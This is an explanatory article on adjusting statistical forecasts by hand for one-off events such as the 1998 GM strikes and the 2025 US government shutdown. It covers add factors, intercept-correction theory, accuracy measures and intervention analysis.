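# Adjusting Statistical Forecasts for One-Off Events: Methods and Accuracy

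## How forecasters write an event into a forecast

Judgemental adjustment means changing a statistical forecast by hand. A model first produces a set of figures from past data. The model may be a single equation for one product's sales or several hundred equations for a national economy. A forecaster then compares the figures with what they know from other sources, and raises or lowers some of them. Economists at central banks, finance ministries and research institutes work this way, as do demand planners, who forecast a company's sales so that it can decide how much to make and stock.

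Many of these adjustments account for a specific event that the model's data do not cover, such as a strike, a tax change, a sales promotion or a war. The forecaster often knows the date fairly well but knows much less about how large the effect will be and how fast it will fade.

### What a model misses when workers walk out

Two strikes at General Motors in the summer of 1998 are a clear example. On 5 June, 3,400 workers walked out of a stamping plant in Flint, Michigan, and a week later 5,800 walked out of a parts plant in the same city. GM's cars and light trucks needed parts from both, so other plants shut down too. Both strikes ended on 29 July. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *General Motors strikes affect employment counts* (1998) found that about 150,000 workers were missing from the July payroll count, most of them laid off because of the strikes, and that the loss was regained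 in August. Vehicle assemblies fell from an annual rate of 12.4 million in May to 8.3 million in July, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Current Economic and Financial Conditions* (1998), a staff briefing for the committee that sets US interest rates. The staff estimated that the strikes lowered industrial production by 0.9 percentage point in both June and July.

Suppose an analyst had forecast payrolls that summer with a simple equation in which next month's employment equals this month's plus the average recent gain. The July forecast would have been about 150,000 too high because the equation has no term for a strike. The August forecast, starting from July's low figure, would have been about 150,000 too low because the equation has no term for the end of a strike either. The equation might still describe ordinary months well.

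Even a more complex model cannot estimate an event's effect if its historical data contain nothing comparable. The main argument for human input in *Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Systematic Events* (2019), a paper on sales promotions, is that statistical methods handle large amounts of history well but cannot always estimate the effect of a sudden break from it. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) describes a similar division of labour in economic forecasting, where models capture long-run tendencies and people assess recent shocks. It also cites evidence that people give such shocks too much weight.

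To write an event into a forecast, forecasters choose the size, sign and timing of its effects. By mid-August the Federal Reserve Board staff knew that the strikes were over and that GM meant to restock its dealers. They expected some trouble getting the assembly lines back up to speed, so they forecast that the motor vehicle sector would take about a quarter of a percentage point off annualised growth in gross domestic product (GDP) in the third quarter, then add almost one and a half points in the fourth.

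### Baselines, residuals and errors

The *baseline forecast* is the figure a statistical model gives before anyone changes it. Studies of macroeconomic forecasting call it the mechanical forecast. An *adjustment* is a change someone makes to the baseline using their judgement. A few institutions publish an unadjusted baseline. For example, the Atlanta Fed makes no subjective adjustments to *GDPNow* (2026), its running estimate of US growth in the current quarter.

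A *residual* is the gap between an observed value and the value a model's equation gives for it. If an equation puts consumer spending at 500 and the statistics office reports 490, the residual is −10. Future periods have no observed residual, so forecasters usually set it to zero. A forecaster who has reason to expect another −10 can enter that instead. Economists call this entry a *residual adjustment* or *add factor*. Econometricians call it an *intercept correction*, a term they often use for an entry that a fixed rule derives from recent residuals.

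The *event effect* is the difference, in each period, between the outcome with the event and the outcome without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if GM's workers had kept working, so an event effect is always an estimate, even years later.

Two averages measure how far forecasts miss. Write e for the error, the outcome minus the forecast, and n for the number of forecasts. Mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) are then:

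MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

Root mean squared error (RMSE) gives large misses more weight than mean absolute error (MAE) does, so the two measures can disagree about whether adjusting for an event improved the forecasts. For example, four baseline forecasts might have errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last caused by a strike. A forecaster adjusts all four, needlessly raising the three small errors to 2 each but cutting the large one to 3. The adjusted forecasts are worse by MAE, which rises from 2 to 2.25, but better by RMSE, which falls from 2.65 to 2.29. In *The State of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, a survey of the American and British record, Fildes and Stekler (1999) warn that outliers, which are common in economic data, especially affect RMSE, and that neither measure is comparable between series of different scale unless the errors are in percentages.

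### The choices behind one entry

An analyst adjusting a forecast for an event must decide when the effect starts and stops, how large it is, whether to state it in units or as a percentage, and how it changes over time. For example, a hypothetical product has a baseline of 800 units a month and a seasonal peak of 1,200 in month 4. An event begins in month 2 and at first reduces the monthly figure by 160 units, or 20 per cent.

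| Entry | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline forecast | 800 | 800 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| Pulse of −160 | 800 | 640 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 800 | 160 |
| Pulse of −160, half made up a month later | 800 | 640 | 880 | 1,200 | 800 | 800 | 80 |
| −160 for two months, then nothing | 800 | 640 | 640 | 1,200 | 800 | 800 | 320 |
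| Level shift of −160 units | 800 | 640 | 640 | 1,040 | 640 | 640 | 800 |
| Level shift of −20 per cent | 800 | 640 | 640 | 960 | 640 | 640 | 880 |
| Decaying effect, −160 at first, half surviving each month | 800 | 640 | 720 | 1,160 | 780 | 790 | 310 |

A *pulse* lasts one period, a *level shift* is permanent, and a *decaying effect* fades over several periods. All six adjusted forecasts are identical in month 2, so a planner who sees sales of exactly 640 that month can confirm the effect's start date and initial size, but not its shape. Depending on the shape, the total loss ranges from 80 to 880 units.

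The additive and percentage forms give different forecasts only when the baseline changes. In month 4, when the baseline is 1,200 units, a loss of 160 units leaves 1,040, while a loss of 20 per cent leaves 960. A strike that stops one production line probably removes a fixed number of units, whereas a new tax on the product is more likely to remove a share of what people would have bought.

To model a decaying effect, the forecaster needs a *decay rate*, the share d of the effect that survives each period. An effect of initial size s has size s × dᵏ after k periods. Its half-life, the time it takes to halve, is ln(0.5)/ln(d), and its total over all periods is s/(1 − d). If s is 160 units and d is 0.5 per month, the half-life is one month and the total is 320 units. If d is 0.8 instead, the half-life is 3.1 months and the total is 800 units. The effect in the first month is the same in both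 cases, so an error in d can matter more than a fair-sized error in s. Forecasters can sometimes estimate d from past events.

There is also a trap in the choice between levels and growth rates. The US federal government shut down on 1 October 2025 for want of appropriations. Four weeks later the Congressional Budget Office's *A Quantitative Analysis of the Effects of the Government Shutdown* (2025) gave a path for the effect, here for a shutdown of four weeks:

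| Effect of a four-week shutdown | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the level of real GDP, billions of 2025 dollars | −18 | +9 | +2 | +1 |
| On annualised quarterly growth, percentage points | −1.0 | +1.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The effect on annualized quarterly growth is about four times the change in the percentage effect on the level. GDP is 0.24 per cent lower than it would have been in the fourth quarter and 0.11 per cent higher in the first, a change of 0.35 points, which adds 1.4 points to first-quarter growth at an annual rate. An analyst who enters −1.0 for fourth-quarter growth and zero for later quarters has therefore lowered the level of GDP permanently. A temporary loss of output needs a positive growth entry after the negative one, which is why the Federal Reserve staff's quarter-point subtraction for GM was followed by such a large addition.

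The budget office built its forecast path by estimating the shutdown's effects separately. Since the end date was unknown, it ran cases of four, six and eight weeks, with fourth-quarter losses of $18 billion, $28 billion and $39 billion. In the four-week case, it put delayed federal spending at $33 billion and the cumulative loss from hours that furloughed staff would never make up at $7 billion. It assumed that agencies would make up half of their missed purchases in the quarter the shutdown ended and half in the next, and it spread the knock-on effect on private demand over four quarters.

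### Entries in a macroeconomic model

In a model of the whole economy the entry goes into an equation. EViews is a statistics package with which economists build and solve such models, and its manual page, EViews' *Using Add Factors*, describes two forms. Write the equation as f(y) = g(x), where y is the variable to forecast, x stands for everything that explains it, and f is a transformation such as a logarithm. The forecaster can add a number a to the equation's intercept or residual:

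f(y) = g(x) + a

or can shift the variable itself:

f(y − a) = g(x)

The intercept and shift forms are equivalent if y stands alone on the left-hand side, but not if the equation is in logarithms. If the baseline for y is 100 and the forecaster wants 90, the intercept form needs a = ln(0.9), about −0.105, and the shift form needs a = −10. If both entries are still in place when the baseline reaches 200, the intercept form gives 180 and the shift form gives 190. The equation form chosen in the software therefore determines whether the effect is a percentage or an additive one, and a forecaster who picks a form for convenience makes that choice without noticing.

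The user then fills in the add factor period by period. One option sets it to zero throughout. Another computes the values that make the equation fit the historical data exactly, which gives a record of past residuals. With a third, the user supplies a target path for a variable, and the program finds the add factor that makes the model follow it. This option suits someone who already has a path for an event's effect, but it can also be used by someone who simply dislikes the model's forecast. The program treats missing values as zeros, so an entry that stops partway through the forecast ends the effect abruptly, even if the user didn't intend that end date. The user can override the values in each scenario, which makes it easy to keep a baseline by solving the model once with the entry and once with zeros. In a linked model, the entry also changes other variables, and where an equation contains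 its own past values, part of the effect carries over into later periods.

Forecasters worked like this for years while publishing little about it. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research in London, like other forecasters, had published papers on its equations but little on the rather flexible way it used them. Surrey and Ormerod, writing for the Institute, set out to "redress the balance somewhat" in *Formal and Informal Aspects of Forecasting With an Econometric Model* (1977). They described a forecast as a blend of formal equations and a complex set of judgements about how those equations had lately behaved and were likely to behave next. From that issue of its *Review* onwards, the Institute intended to print a table of its residual adjustments regularly, as background to its quarterly forecasts. Outsiders could then see how far the staff had adjusted each equation, which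 is much of what they need to judge the staff's work.

Surrey and Ormerod also considered the alternative of including the event in the model through a *dummy variable*, which equals 1 while some influence is at work and 0 otherwise. An equation with a strike dummy, for example, would estimate the effect of past strikes and apply it to the next one. In their experience this rarely worked. A dummy assumes that the influence has the same quantitative effect whenever it operates, which they thought was often implausible. Their example was an incomes policy, a government limit on pay rises, which may be strict one year and widely ignored another. A strike dummy likewise gives a three-day stoppage and a two-month one the same monthly effect unless the modeller adds something to distinguish them. Forecasters can choose a different add factor for each event, but its size rests only on their own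 estimate.

### Entries in sales planning

*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on automating the planner's part of the work, describes the usual routine in companies, in which a computer system produces an initial statistical forecast and demand planners review and change it. Planners don't need equations to do this. They replace the system's figure for one stock keeping unit (SKU), which is a single product in the company's records, in one week or month. If the system forecasts 800 packs and the planner expects a promotion to sell 1,100, the planner types 1,100, and the adjustment is +300. The planner has to enter any effect on other periods separately. Someone who thinks that shoppers will stock up during the promotion and buy less afterwards must also lower the forecasts for later weeks, or the forecast will include the rise in sales but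 not the fall that follows.

Committees also use judgement to adjust statistical forecasts. *Judgmental adjustments*, part of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, gives the example of Australia's Tourism Forecasting Committee. A unit in the national tourism agency ran the models. A technical committee of researchers, economists and advisers changed the results by consensus, and a second committee of industry and government experts then changed them again. Readers cannot tell from the published figure alone how much the models and each committee contributed.

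### Events, and models that have gone off track

Fildes and Stekler list four reasons why a model builder may override a model. One is a structural break, in which a relationship in the economy has changed since the period used to estimate the equation. Another is error in an estimated parameter. Part of a recent residual may come from a parameter that has changed, and their example is again an incomes policy that constrains wages. The other two are measurement error, which arises when the model's input data are liable to major revision, and current information from outside the model, such as monthly figures that cast doubt on its forecast for the quarter.

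An announced strike fits best under outside information and a new tax under structural breaks, but none of the four categories is defined by a type of event. A forecaster may distrust a preliminary trade figure, or notice that an equation's predictions have been too high for a year, without being able to identify an event that explains the problem. According to the EViews guide, add factors are most often used for the second kind of problem. The equation fits badly near the end of the historical data, the forecaster suspects that this will continue, and the add factor smooths the transition from history to forecast.

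The two kinds of entry can look the same in a table of residual adjustments but call for opposite actions, and a forecaster can tell them apart only by knowing about the event. In the simple payroll equation of 1998, for example, the residual for July was about −150,000. An analyst who took this as a sign that the equation had gone off track would enter another −150,000 for August, and the forecast would be about 300,000 too low when the workers came back. An analyst who knew that the strikes had ended on 29 July would enter +150,000.

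Opinions differ on how far forecasters should correct a model when they have no specific event to point to. The OTexts textbook advises against adjusting for a pattern the model has supposedly missed, since people tend to read patterns into noise, and would keep adjustments for important information the model lacks. Macroeconomic forecasters are more willing to make such corrections. People also change forecasts for reasons that have little to do with missed patterns or new information. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, mention the wish to feel ownership of a forecast or to justify one's job, political interference, and optimism. A large unexplained adjustment in a company's files is therefore weak evidence that the planner had an event in mind.

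### What a fair test needs

To find out whether event adjustments improve forecasts, a researcher needs a record of each case's baseline forecast, adjusted forecast, and outcome, and of the reason the forecaster gave at the time. The gain or loss in accuracy from the adjustment, which company forecasters call *forecast value added*, is the baseline's absolute error minus the adjusted forecast's absolute error.

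The baseline must date from before any adjustment and rest on the same outside assumptions as the adjusted forecast. Most economic models take some inputs, such as oil prices or tax rates, from the forecaster, and Fildes and Stekler report that model builders use these inputs to steer their results. They therefore split the error of a published forecast into parts due to the model, the adjustments and the inputs. Suppose growth turns out at 1.0 per cent. With the correct inputs, the model would have given 2.0 without the adjustments and 1.5 with them. The published forecast, which used the adjustments and the inputs the forecasters actually assumed, was 1.8. The final error of −0.8 combines a model error of −1.0, a gain of 0.5 from the adjustments, and a loss of 0.3 from the wrong inputs. A researcher who has only the published forecast and the outcome cannot separate these parts. The baseline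 should also exclude the event, because a planner who adds a promotion that the system has already allowed for counts it twice.

The recorded outcome can also change, because statistics offices revise their figures. Stephen McNees, who tracked American forecasters for many years, scored them against the latest data. Victor Zarnowitz preferred the first revised figures because he thought forecasters should not have to predict later revisions. For one set of forecasts of real US output growth from 1971 to 1976, the mean absolute error was 1.86 points using the data available in 1976 and 1.55 points using the data available in 1985.

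The reason for an adjustment is the part of the record most often missing. Fildes and Stekler cite a 1992 call for forecasters to state their reasons explicitly and a 1994 proposal for software that would codify those reasons. Petropoulos and colleagues note that having to write down a reason can also discourage unnecessary changes.

The 2025 shutdown shows how much these records matter. It ended on 12 November after six weeks, and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that a shutdown of that length would reduce fourth-quarter growth by 1.5 percentage points. Subtracting that loss from the final GDPNow estimate of 3.0 per cent gives an adjusted forecast of 1.5 per cent. *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) gave the first official figure as 1.4 per cent. Quartz (2026) reported that the official estimate had fallen to 0.5 per cent by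 April, partly because of new data on wholesale inventories. The subtraction reduces the forecast error by 1.5 points against either figure.

This result is much weaker than it looks. GDPNow takes in data as the quarter goes along, so its 3.0 may already have included some of the shutdown's effect. The Bureau of Economic Analysis attributed about 1.0 point of lost growth to the reduction in federal employees' services, but said it could not separate the shutdown's other effects from the rest of the data. Exports also fell that quarter, and bad news of that kind makes a downward adjustment look more accurate even if it was made for another reason. Professional forecasters were free to allow for the shutdown, and their average in a Reuters survey was also 3.0 per cent, with individual forecasts from 1.5 to 4.2, according to investingLive (2026). Some of them may have ignored the shutdown, and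 others may have taken off a point or more from a higher baseline, but nobody can tell without knowing their baselines and reasons.

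## What forecasting theory says about the size and decay of an adjustment

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry developed much of the theory of adjustment in the 1990s. They wanted to explain why economic models forecast so badly after an abrupt change in the economy, and why a correction as crude as adding back the model's latest error could help. *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) compares four ways of applying such a correction. Its size is based on recent residuals, so the forecaster doesn't need to know anything about the event that caused them. But a correction carries through to later forecasts in the same way however its size was chosen, so part of the theory also applies to a forecaster who is guessing at the effect of next month's strike.

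### How a model carries an entry forward

Clements and Hendry work with several linked variables, but one is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose each period's value depends on the last with weight r:

yₜ = c + r·yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here c is the intercept, r lies between 0 and 1, and e is noise with mean zero and variance σ². To forecast several periods ahead, the forecaster sets future noise to zero and uses each forecast to calculate the next. An entry of size a in the first period therefore raises the second forecast by r × a and the third by r² × a, without any further entries.

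With r = 0.5 and an adjustment of 2, the four schemes change the forecast as follows:

| Scheme | Entries in the equation | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the adjustment constant | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| Apply it in the first period only | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Add it once to the finished forecast for h periods ahead | none | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
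| Tail it off, here by half each period | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

According to Clements and Hendry, perhaps the most common practice is to hold the adjustment constant. If the forecaster adds a = 2 every period and a share r = 0.5 of each period's change carries over to the next, the total change to the forecast is 2 in period 1 and 3 in period 2, and it approaches a/(1 − r) = 4 in the long run. So a forecaster who enters a constant 2 because the event should raise the outcome by 2 eventually raises the forecast by twice that.

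Forecasters can make a similar mistake when an event's effect fades. A forecaster who expects the effect to halve each period might enter adjustments of 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. But the model already carries half of each period's effect into the next, so each new entry is added to what remains of the earlier ones. The forecast changes by 2, 2, 1.5, 1 and so on, for a total of 8 instead of the intended 4. The correct adjustment is 2 in the first period and nothing afterwards.

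To get a chosen path of effects s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the forecaster has to subtract what the lag will supply anyway. The entry for period h is

aₕ = sₕ − r·sₕ₋₁

For r = 0.5 this gives:

| Event effect the forecaster wants | Effect in periods 1 to 4 | Entries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2, −1, 0, 0 |
| Decaying effect, half surviving | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Decaying effect, 80 per cent surviving | 2, 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 | 2, 0.6, 0.48, 0.38 |
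| Level shift | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| Level shift that builds up to 4 | 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

Any effect that fades faster than the model's own lag needs an entry of the opposite sign after the first. In the payroll equation for the General Motors strikes, r is 1, the extreme case, so an entry for July needed an equal and opposite one in August. This formula won't fit larger models exactly, because they have more lags and their equations are linked. The forecaster can still solve the model with and without the entry and check whether the difference resembles the event's expected effect.

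Clements and Hendry had this problem in their own test. Their unemployment equation was entirely in changes, so nothing returned the level to its earlier path, and the effect of a constant entry accumulated each quarter. With r = 1, a constant entry of 2 raises the forecast level by 2, 4, 6 and 8 over four quarters. Their mean squared errors grew sharply, and for that equation they switched to an entry that tailed off.

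### Removing bias and copying noise

If the intercept c rises permanently by δ in the last period of data, the residual for that period is δ + e, where e is the period's noise. An unadjusted forecast will be too low by δ on average in the next period, by δ(1 + r) in the period after, and so on. This average error is the forecast's *bias*. Carrying the residual forward as a constant entry removes the bias because it adds the missing amount, on average, at every horizon.

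The correction also adds the residual's noise to the forecast. One period ahead, the error contains both next period's noise and the last period's, so its variance doubles from σ² to 2σ². Further ahead, the variance more than doubles, because the equation accumulates the added noise just as it accumulates the correction. With r = 0.5, the variance four periods ahead is 4.84σ² with the correction, compared with 1.33σ² without it.

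Mean squared error, the square of RMSE, equals the squared bias plus the variance. The next table applies the four schemes to forecasts four periods ahead, with r = 0.5 and σ = 1. The last column shows the effect of correcting by the last residual when the intercept has not changed.

| Scheme | Bias left after a shift of 2 | Error variance | RMSE after a shift of 2 | RMSE if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
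| No correction | 3.75 | 1.33 | 3.92 | 1.15 |
| Held constant | 0 | 4.84 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| First period only | 3.50 | 1.34 | 3.69 | 1.16 |
| Added once to the finished forecast | 1.75 | 2.33 | 2.32 | 1.53 |
| Tailed off by half | 2.75 | 1.58 | 3.02 | 1.26 |

An unnecessary correction causes no bias, because the noise averages zero, but holding it constant nearly doubles the RMSE. Applying the correction only in the first period adds little error when it is unnecessary, but does little to improve forecasts four periods ahead when it is needed. Clements and Hendry point out that the constant scheme must be the most accurate for a large enough permanent shift, because the other schemes leave a bias that grows with the size of the shift.

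Full correction under the constant scheme lowers the expected squared forecast error whenever the shift, δ, exceeds σ, the standard deviation of the noise. Compared with no correction, the scheme removes a squared bias proportional to δ² and adds a variance proportional to σ². Both are multiplied by the same factor, which grows with the horizon, so the threshold is the same at every horizon. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008), in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*, find much the same threshold for an effect that builds up gradually.

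Forecasters can reduce the noise by averaging several residuals. The mean of the last four residuals has a quarter of the noise variance of a single residual. It contains all of δ if the shift happened at least four periods ago, but only a quarter of δ if the shift happened last period. Castle and colleagues find that averaging two residuals lowers the one-step error variance from 2σ² to 1.5σ² but reintroduces some bias, because the older residual dates from when the effect was smaller.

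### The best weight on a noisy adjustment

A forecaster can also enter only part of the residual. Let w be the weight on it. One period ahead the forecast error is (1 − w)δ, the part of the shift left uncorrected, minus w times the old noise, plus the new noise. Its mean squared error is

MSE = (1 − w)²δ² + w²σ² + σ²

Differentiating with respect to w and setting the result to zero gives −2(1 − w)δ² + 2wσ² = 0, and so

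w = δ² / (δ² + σ²)

The best weight is below 1 whenever there is any noise. Full correction (w = 1) leaves no bias, so reducing the weight slightly adds very little squared bias and lowers the variance from noise by more. For a shift of twice σ the best weight is 0.8, and for a shift of half σ it is 0.2. When the shift equals σ, full correction and no correction both give a mean squared error of 2σ², and a half correction gives 1.5σ². If the forecaster holds the entry constant, the best weight is the same at every horizon.

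Forecasters don't know δ in advance. A forecaster who wants to use the same weight every time can replace δ² with its average over many occasions, including those when nothing changed. If a shift of 2σ occurs one time in ten, the average is 0.4σ² and the best weight drops to 0.29. If the forecaster knows that a new tax took effect that month, a shift is more likely than in most months, which justifies a weight much nearer 0.8. Knowing when an event happened therefore helps a forecaster interpret a residual, even with little idea of the size of the effect.

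The same algebra works for an estimate that a person makes of a coming event. Call the estimate g, and suppose it equals the true effect plus an error that is unrelated to the effect. If events of this kind have an average effect of m, the best entry is

m + w(g − m), with w = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of estimation errors)

Suppose past strikes at a firm cut monthly output by 10 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the errors in the planner's estimates also have a standard deviation of 4 points. The planner should then lower an estimate of 18 per cent for the next strike to 14 per cent, halfway to the average for past strikes. The planner adjusts towards that average, which would be zero only if such events usually had no effect.

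The weight should not always be below 1. A planner who has already allowed for the uncertainty in an estimate should not shrink it again, and one who habitually underestimates the effects of events needs a weight above 1. Only a record of adjustments and outcomes can show which case applies. Researchers have estimated such weights from real forecasters' records and have tested rules that shrink adjustments in practice.

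The weight also becomes outdated. If successive forecast errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight on the last error is ρ, and a full correction helps only if ρ is above one half. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports simulations that average two forecasts and change the persistence of their errors halfway through. After persistence fell from 0.8 to 0.2 in one forecast and from 0.6 to 0.1 in the other, correcting by a fixed share of past errors made the mean squared error 11 per cent higher than not correcting. Correcting by a share estimated from the history made it 21 per cent higher, because the estimate was slow to adapt. When persistence rose by the same amount, the fixed share cut the mean squared error by 45 per cent and the estimated share cut it by 38 per cent.

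### Differencing as an alternative

After a permanent shift, the uncorrected model goes wrong because it keeps pulling its forecasts towards the old average. Clements and Hendry call such models *equilibrium correction* models, including those that tie several variables together by a long-run relationship. If that relationship has moved, the model still corrects towards the old equilibrium.

A forecaster can get rid of the old average by *differencing*, that is, by forecasting changes. Subtracting last period's equation from this period's removes the intercept, and the forecast becomes

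yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + r(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

Adding the last residual to the original forecast gives exactly this. The original forecast is c + r·yₜ and the residual is yₜ − c − r·yₜ₋₁, so the c's cancel when the two are added. Hendry (1997), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, shows the same thing using the forecast errors. The corrected forecast's error is the change in the original forecast's error from one period to the next, so a lasting error cancels out but the noise from both periods remains. Castle and colleagues accordingly get identical one-step mean squared errors for the two methods.

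Differencing is convenient when a forecaster suspects that something has shifted but can't say what. It is less helpful for studying policy. Hendry warns that such mechanical devices would keep predicting the same outcome however strongly the government responded, so a model that forecasts well after a break may be no guide to the effect of a tax change.

Both methods also assume that the change is lasting, which a single residual cannot show. Suppose the event in the table above happened in the last observed period and left a residual of 2. The entry for the next period should be 2 if the intercept has risen permanently, 1 if the level has jumped once and will stay there, 0 if the effect fades at the model's own rate, and −1 if the event was a pulse. An error in the latest data acts like a pulse. If the preliminary figure is 2 too high, the next forecast starts out 1 too high, and carrying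 the residual forward makes it 3 too high.

### British wages, prices and unemployment after 1979

Clements and Hendry tested the corrections on a small model of hourly earnings, retail prices and unemployment in the United Kingdom. They estimated the model once, on data up to the fourth quarter of 1979, then forecast up to twelve quarters ahead from that quarter and from each later one until the data ended in early 1993. This gave 53 forecasts one quarter ahead and 42 forecasts twelve quarters ahead. The period was suitable for the test because the recession of 1979–81 and the Thatcher government's change of policy may have altered the long-run relationship between the three variables. Without correction, the model's one-quarter forecasts of earnings growth were about 0.8 percentage points too high on average, while actual growth averaged about 2 per cent a quarter.

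The table gives their results for the level of earnings, in approximate percentages. The RMSE columns combine their bias and standard deviation, and a negative bias means the forecasts were too high.

| Forecast of earnings | Bias, 4 quarters | Std dev., 4 quarters | RMSE, 4 quarters | Bias, 12 quarters | Std dev., 12 quarters | RMSE, 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −3.6 | 3.8 | 5.2 | −8.9 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
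| Last residual, held constant | −0.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 | −3.2 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Average of last four residuals, held constant | −1.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 | −4.1 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Last residual, first quarter only | −3.0 | 3.3 | 4.5 | −8.7 | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Model in changes, no correction | −1.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 | −7.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 |

Holding the last residual constant removed most of the bias at both four and twelve quarters. At four quarters this improved the forecasts despite the added noise, but at twelve the standard deviation had more than tripled and the corrected forecasts were clearly worse than the uncorrected ones. The correction already increased the error at eight quarters, where the RMSE was 8.1 without it and 8.8 with it. Averaging four residuals removed slightly less bias but added much less noise, and it still improved the forecasts slightly at twelve quarters. The model in changes was about as accurate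 as the best correction at four quarters and more accurate than all of them at twelve.

In the one-variable theory, the horizon should not affect whether a full correction improves accuracy. It probably did here because the gap between the model and the economy kept changing during the 1980s, which made a residual a fair guide to the next year but a poor one to the third. If so, this would be a reason for gradually reducing an adjustment over the horizon when the forecaster doesn't understand its cause. The evidence is limited, however, because the forecasts overlap heavily and come from one country after one upheaval.

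Clements and Hendry's own charts make the correction look better, because their summary measure adds up the mean squared errors of all three variables. At twelve quarters, unemployment accounts for about 95 per cent of the uncorrected model's total. Holding the last residual constant in the earnings and price equations lowers that total by about 17 per cent, because it improves the unemployment forecasts, which depend on earnings growth. But the RMSE for earnings rises by nearly a third and the RMSE for prices doubles, from 7.4 to 15.2, so the pooled figure is misleading for anyone who needs a wage forecast.

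More recent results from electricity forecasting are just as uneven. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) reports that an intercept correction improved forecasts of electricity demand in six of seven zones. The improvement averaged 18 per cent across all seven and exceeded 70 per cent in Hungary, where the grid operators' forecasts had a slowly moving bias that a running average of past errors could remove. In Denmark, where the original forecast was already the most accurate, the correction made it 23 per cent worse. The correction improved nothing on the paper's separate benchmark data.

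### Events that have left no residual

All of these corrections work only if the residual already reflects the change. Hendry writes that almost any statistical procedure will forecast wrongly when the break occurs. The payroll equation's residual for May 1998 did not reflect the June walkout at General Motors, so adding it to the June forecast would have added only noise.

The general framework in Clements and Hendry's *A theory of intercept corrections* (1998) is based partly on information about future events. It therefore allows adjustments for events such as an announced strike, but a forecaster cannot use the formulas for bias and variance to decide whether to enter 50,000 jobs or 150,000.

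Once an announced change starts to affect the data, the forecaster can begin to estimate its size and shape. Castle and colleagues study Britain's Banking Act of 1984, which allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts. People moved savings into those accounts, and a model of M1, the money held in cash and current accounts, gave forecasts that were far too low. The effect grew gradually because customers didn't all learn of the change at once, so Castle and colleagues gave the new interest rate a weight that rose along a curve, to about 0.6 after a year and almost 1 after two.

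They then checked how early a forecaster could have used such a curve. The first estimates, made three quarters into the change, were implausible. By the second quarter of 1985, still within a year of the change, the estimates were sensible, and using them cut the RMSE of the money forecasts by 55 per cent. A plain intercept correction was even more accurate at first, but the curve was more accurate after three quarters. The shape of the curve came from studies published years after the Act, so a forecaster in 1985 would probably have found this harder.

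When an effect builds up in this way, the first residual also understates its eventual size. In a numerical example from the same paper, the effect is 0.18 in the first period and eventually reaches 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Carrying the first residual forward still lowers the one-step RMSE from 0.34 to 0.20, but the adjustment omits most of the eventual effect.

Before the event, the size of the adjustment has to come from something other than the series' recent errors. Clements and Hendry suggest in *Macro-Economic Forecasting and Modelling* (1995) that if a planned policy change is reasonably like earlier ones, forecasters may be able to base a pattern of adjustments on the errors the model made after those changes.

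## Estimating an event's effect from similar past events

If a similar event has happened before, the forecaster can measure its effect. The statisticians George Box and George Tiao set out a formal method for this in *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems* (1975) and applied it to smog in Los Angeles and to the consumer price index. Twenty years later, Clements and Hendry suggested learning from a model's errors after earlier policy changes.

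### Fitting a shape to one past event

Intervention analysis splits a series into two parts:

yₜ = mₜ + Nₜ

N is what the series would have done undisturbed, and the analyst models it from the series' own past. The event effect is m, which is zero before the event. The analyst picks a shape for m from what they know about the event, then estimates the numbers in that shape from the data. A textbook chapter on the method, *Time Series Regression Models*, sets out the usual shapes. For an effect that arrives at once and then fades, the equation is

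mₜ = d·mₜ₋₁ + w·Pₜ

where P is 1 in the event's first period and 0 in all others. This is the familiar decaying effect with an initial size of w, so its total is w/(1 − d) and its half-life is ln(0.5)/ln(d).

For an event that stays in force, such as a new law, the analyst replaces P with a variable that is 1 from the start date onwards. The effect then builds from w towards a permanent w/(1 − d), and the same half-life formula gives the time to get halfway. Analysts can also add shapes together, as in the chapter's example of a sale that sets off a rush of buying and then depresses demand.

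Here are two fading effects that both start at 40:

| Decay rate d | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Total, first four periods | Total, all periods | Half-life in periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 14.4 | 8.6 | 87 | 100 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 25.6 | 20.5 | 118 | 200 | 3.1 |

A forecaster who uses a rate d of 0.6 when the true rate is 0.8 gets half the true total. Entering a first-period effect w of 20 when it should be 40 also halves the total. Over only four periods, the error in d matters less, giving a total of 87 instead of 118 when w is 40. So a planner ordering stock for next week mostly needs an accurate w, while a finance ministry estimating a year's lost revenue needs an accurate d just as much.

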